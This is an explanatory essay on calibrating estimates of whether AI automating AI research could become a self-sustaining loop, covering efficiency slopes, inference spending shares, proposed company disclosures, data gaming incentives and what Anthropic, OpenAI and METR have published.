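The tenfold row uses Anson Ho's guess for all of training, which puts AI past the threshold. Published estimates of efficiency growth vary too much to rule this out. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues leave out what companies spend on inference for their own agents, because nobody outside the companies knows the amount. If it were 5% of research spending and growing 100-fold a year, the threshold would be about 18%.

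The 6.5 is the slope from regressing models' index scores on their training compute. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope may overstate the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues compared models within Meta's Llama families, which gives a slope of about 3.7 when converted to index points.

A lower slope raises the threshold less than the table suggests, because better algorithms must then account for more of the index's actual rise of about 15 points a year. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. With a slope of 6.5, compute adds 9.8 points and algorithms add 5.2, so the threshold is ln 3 / 5.2, or 21%. With a slope of 3.7, algorithms add 9.4 points and the threshold is 12%, which is still above 9%. But if training compute has hardly grown since 2024, algorithms supplied nearly all of the 15 points, and the threshold falls to about 7%. Whether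 the threshold is above 9% therefore depends on how fast training compute has grown, and companies have mostly stopped publishing how much they use.

Using the regression requires that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this by finding that many algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms get so far ahead of the available training compute that improving them further no longer raises capability, so the loop would stall.

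The estimate of 9% per point has three problems. The survey asked about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap to Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure describes people's productivity, while the loop depends on the rise in total research effort, which includes chips. The 9% is also an average over a period when the gain per point was probably rising. The last row of the table uses only Anthropic's surveys from September 2025 and April 2026, and assumes the index rose at its usual pace between them. The result is close to the threshold, but Mythos was above the usual trend, and accounting for that would lower the gain per point.

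Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but 9% and 15% differ by a factor of only 1.7. Much of that disagreement could come from the uplift figure. With an uplift of 2 and a labour exponent of 0.55, the gain is 2.4% per point and the loop falls short by a factor of about 6.5.

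The calibration also leaves out the loop in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. Because of that loop, progress could sustain itself with a smaller gain per point.

### What Cunningham and colleagues ask for

They ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would narrow the range of estimates for algorithmic efficiency. They also ask for efficiency estimates at several sizes of training run, to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale.

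One proposal is for AI companies to report their research spending divided into staff, data, experimental compute and inference, and how these amounts change over time. Total spending would also help, but each company would have to publish its own price index, because chips get cheaper quickly and wages do not.

The share of research spending that goes to inference would give a second estimate of the third link. Cunningham and colleagues treat the AI workforce as inference compute multiplied by a quality factor that rises with capability. Estimates from 2023 imply that one more index point is worth about 15–30% more inference. If companies spend efficiently, that gain raises total research effort in proportion to inference's share of the research budget, so a company spending 10% of that budget on inference would gain 1.5–3% per point. By this estimate, the gain would reach the 15% threshold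 only if inference took up at least half of all research spending. The calculation assumes that people, chips and agents can partly replace one another, and the 2023 estimates are old.

They also call for data on how well AI does on real problems in training language models, and on what a company gets for each extra dollar it spends on agents, people or both. METR has tried a version of this on the NanoGPT speed-run. Agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains flattened after a few thousand dollars a run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, judging by interviews with contributors, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run.

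The most ambitious request is for companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute. Managers normally give more chips to the projects they expect to succeed, which makes compute look more productive than it is, and random assignment would remove this bias. Economists have tried to use past changes in the prices of labour and compute to estimate how well each replaces the other, with inconclusive results. An experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

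The three answers can be combined to estimate how easily researchers and compute substitute for each other. Suppose managers say that doubling both would double progress. If they also say 1.46 for researchers alone and 1.37 for compute alone, the answers match Greenblatt's rule, with exponents of 0.55 for researchers and 0.45 for compute. If they instead say 1.4 and 1.3, doubling both helps more than the two separate gains multiplied together, and the CES formula that Kwa used gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.56. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of researchers would speed up progress by no more than 2.7 times with compute fixed, whereas Greenblatt's rule sets no limit.

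The two sets of answers differ by only 0.06 and 0.07, too small a difference for anyone to judge, so a company would need to ask many managers. Even then, the answers could share a bias. Questions about a tenfold change would separate the two cases more clearly, though managers have less experience with such changes.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

The easiest items to provide on both lists are accounting figures. Companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, so dividing it between staff and compute takes little work. Chan and colleagues would treat a rising compute share as a possible sign of automation, and Cunningham and colleagues would use each input's share to estimate its exponent, so one published figure would serve both purposes. The trials would require far more resources, particularly those that vary how much compute a team gets.

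Chan and colleagues rate compute by type of use, one of the most informative figures, as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productive its research is. They suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. This would protect companies' secrets, but industry totals can't show whether one company is close to the threshold.

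Companies could reveal less by publishing only growth rates, but this would lose a lot of information. OpenAI disclosed that internal coding agents' share of its research compute grew 100-fold in six months, which could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.1% to 10%. Depending on the actual shares, the inference-share method could give a gain per point of anywhere from almost nothing to about 3%.

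Companies have reasons to distort the data in both directions. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention, while a company that sells AI gains from looking productive. A company can easily influence both staff polls and the manager question, since it chooses who answers and how to word the questions. Spending totals are harder to distort because auditors and tax authorities check them, although a company could still choose whether to count an agent that runs experiments as inference or as experimental compute. A randomised trial is difficult to fake, but a company can easily leave it unpublished. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations collect the data using standard methods.

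### What companies have published so far

Outside evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. The closest a company has come to adopting the proposals is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. It covers AI's share of research work, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. Chan and colleagues have metrics in all three areas, but Anthropic's figures aren't enough for a calibration. For compute, Mint reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one July week, which doesn't show how the rest was divided between experiments, final training runs and agents.

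Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly and says that other companies could publish comparable figures, but it acknowledges that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's staff surveys correspond to another of Chan and colleagues' metrics, but the results of different surveys can't be directly compared. OpenAI has published agent runtimes and inference spending per researcher, which give some idea of the cost of inference but not its share of the budget.

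In an amended filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI. Companies have strong legal reasons not to mislead investors in such filings, but the statement is a warning about what may happen and includes no measurement.

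METR's autumn study shows that a company can share much more in private than in public. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR saw internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and that Anthropic shared much more than METR had expected. Anthropic's redactions kept most of this from the public. The stated reason, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), was that the information might help other companies develop similar techniques.

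The requested data could help resolve a dispute that the redactions leave open. METR is convinced that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. Sceptics quoted by Hyperdimensional reply that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Both claims could be true, because that spending pays for experiments as well as training. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling experimental compute speeds up software progress by 37% even without help from AI. If Anthropic published its experimental compute for each quarter since 2024, outsiders could estimate how much of the acceleration could be due to AI rather than compute.
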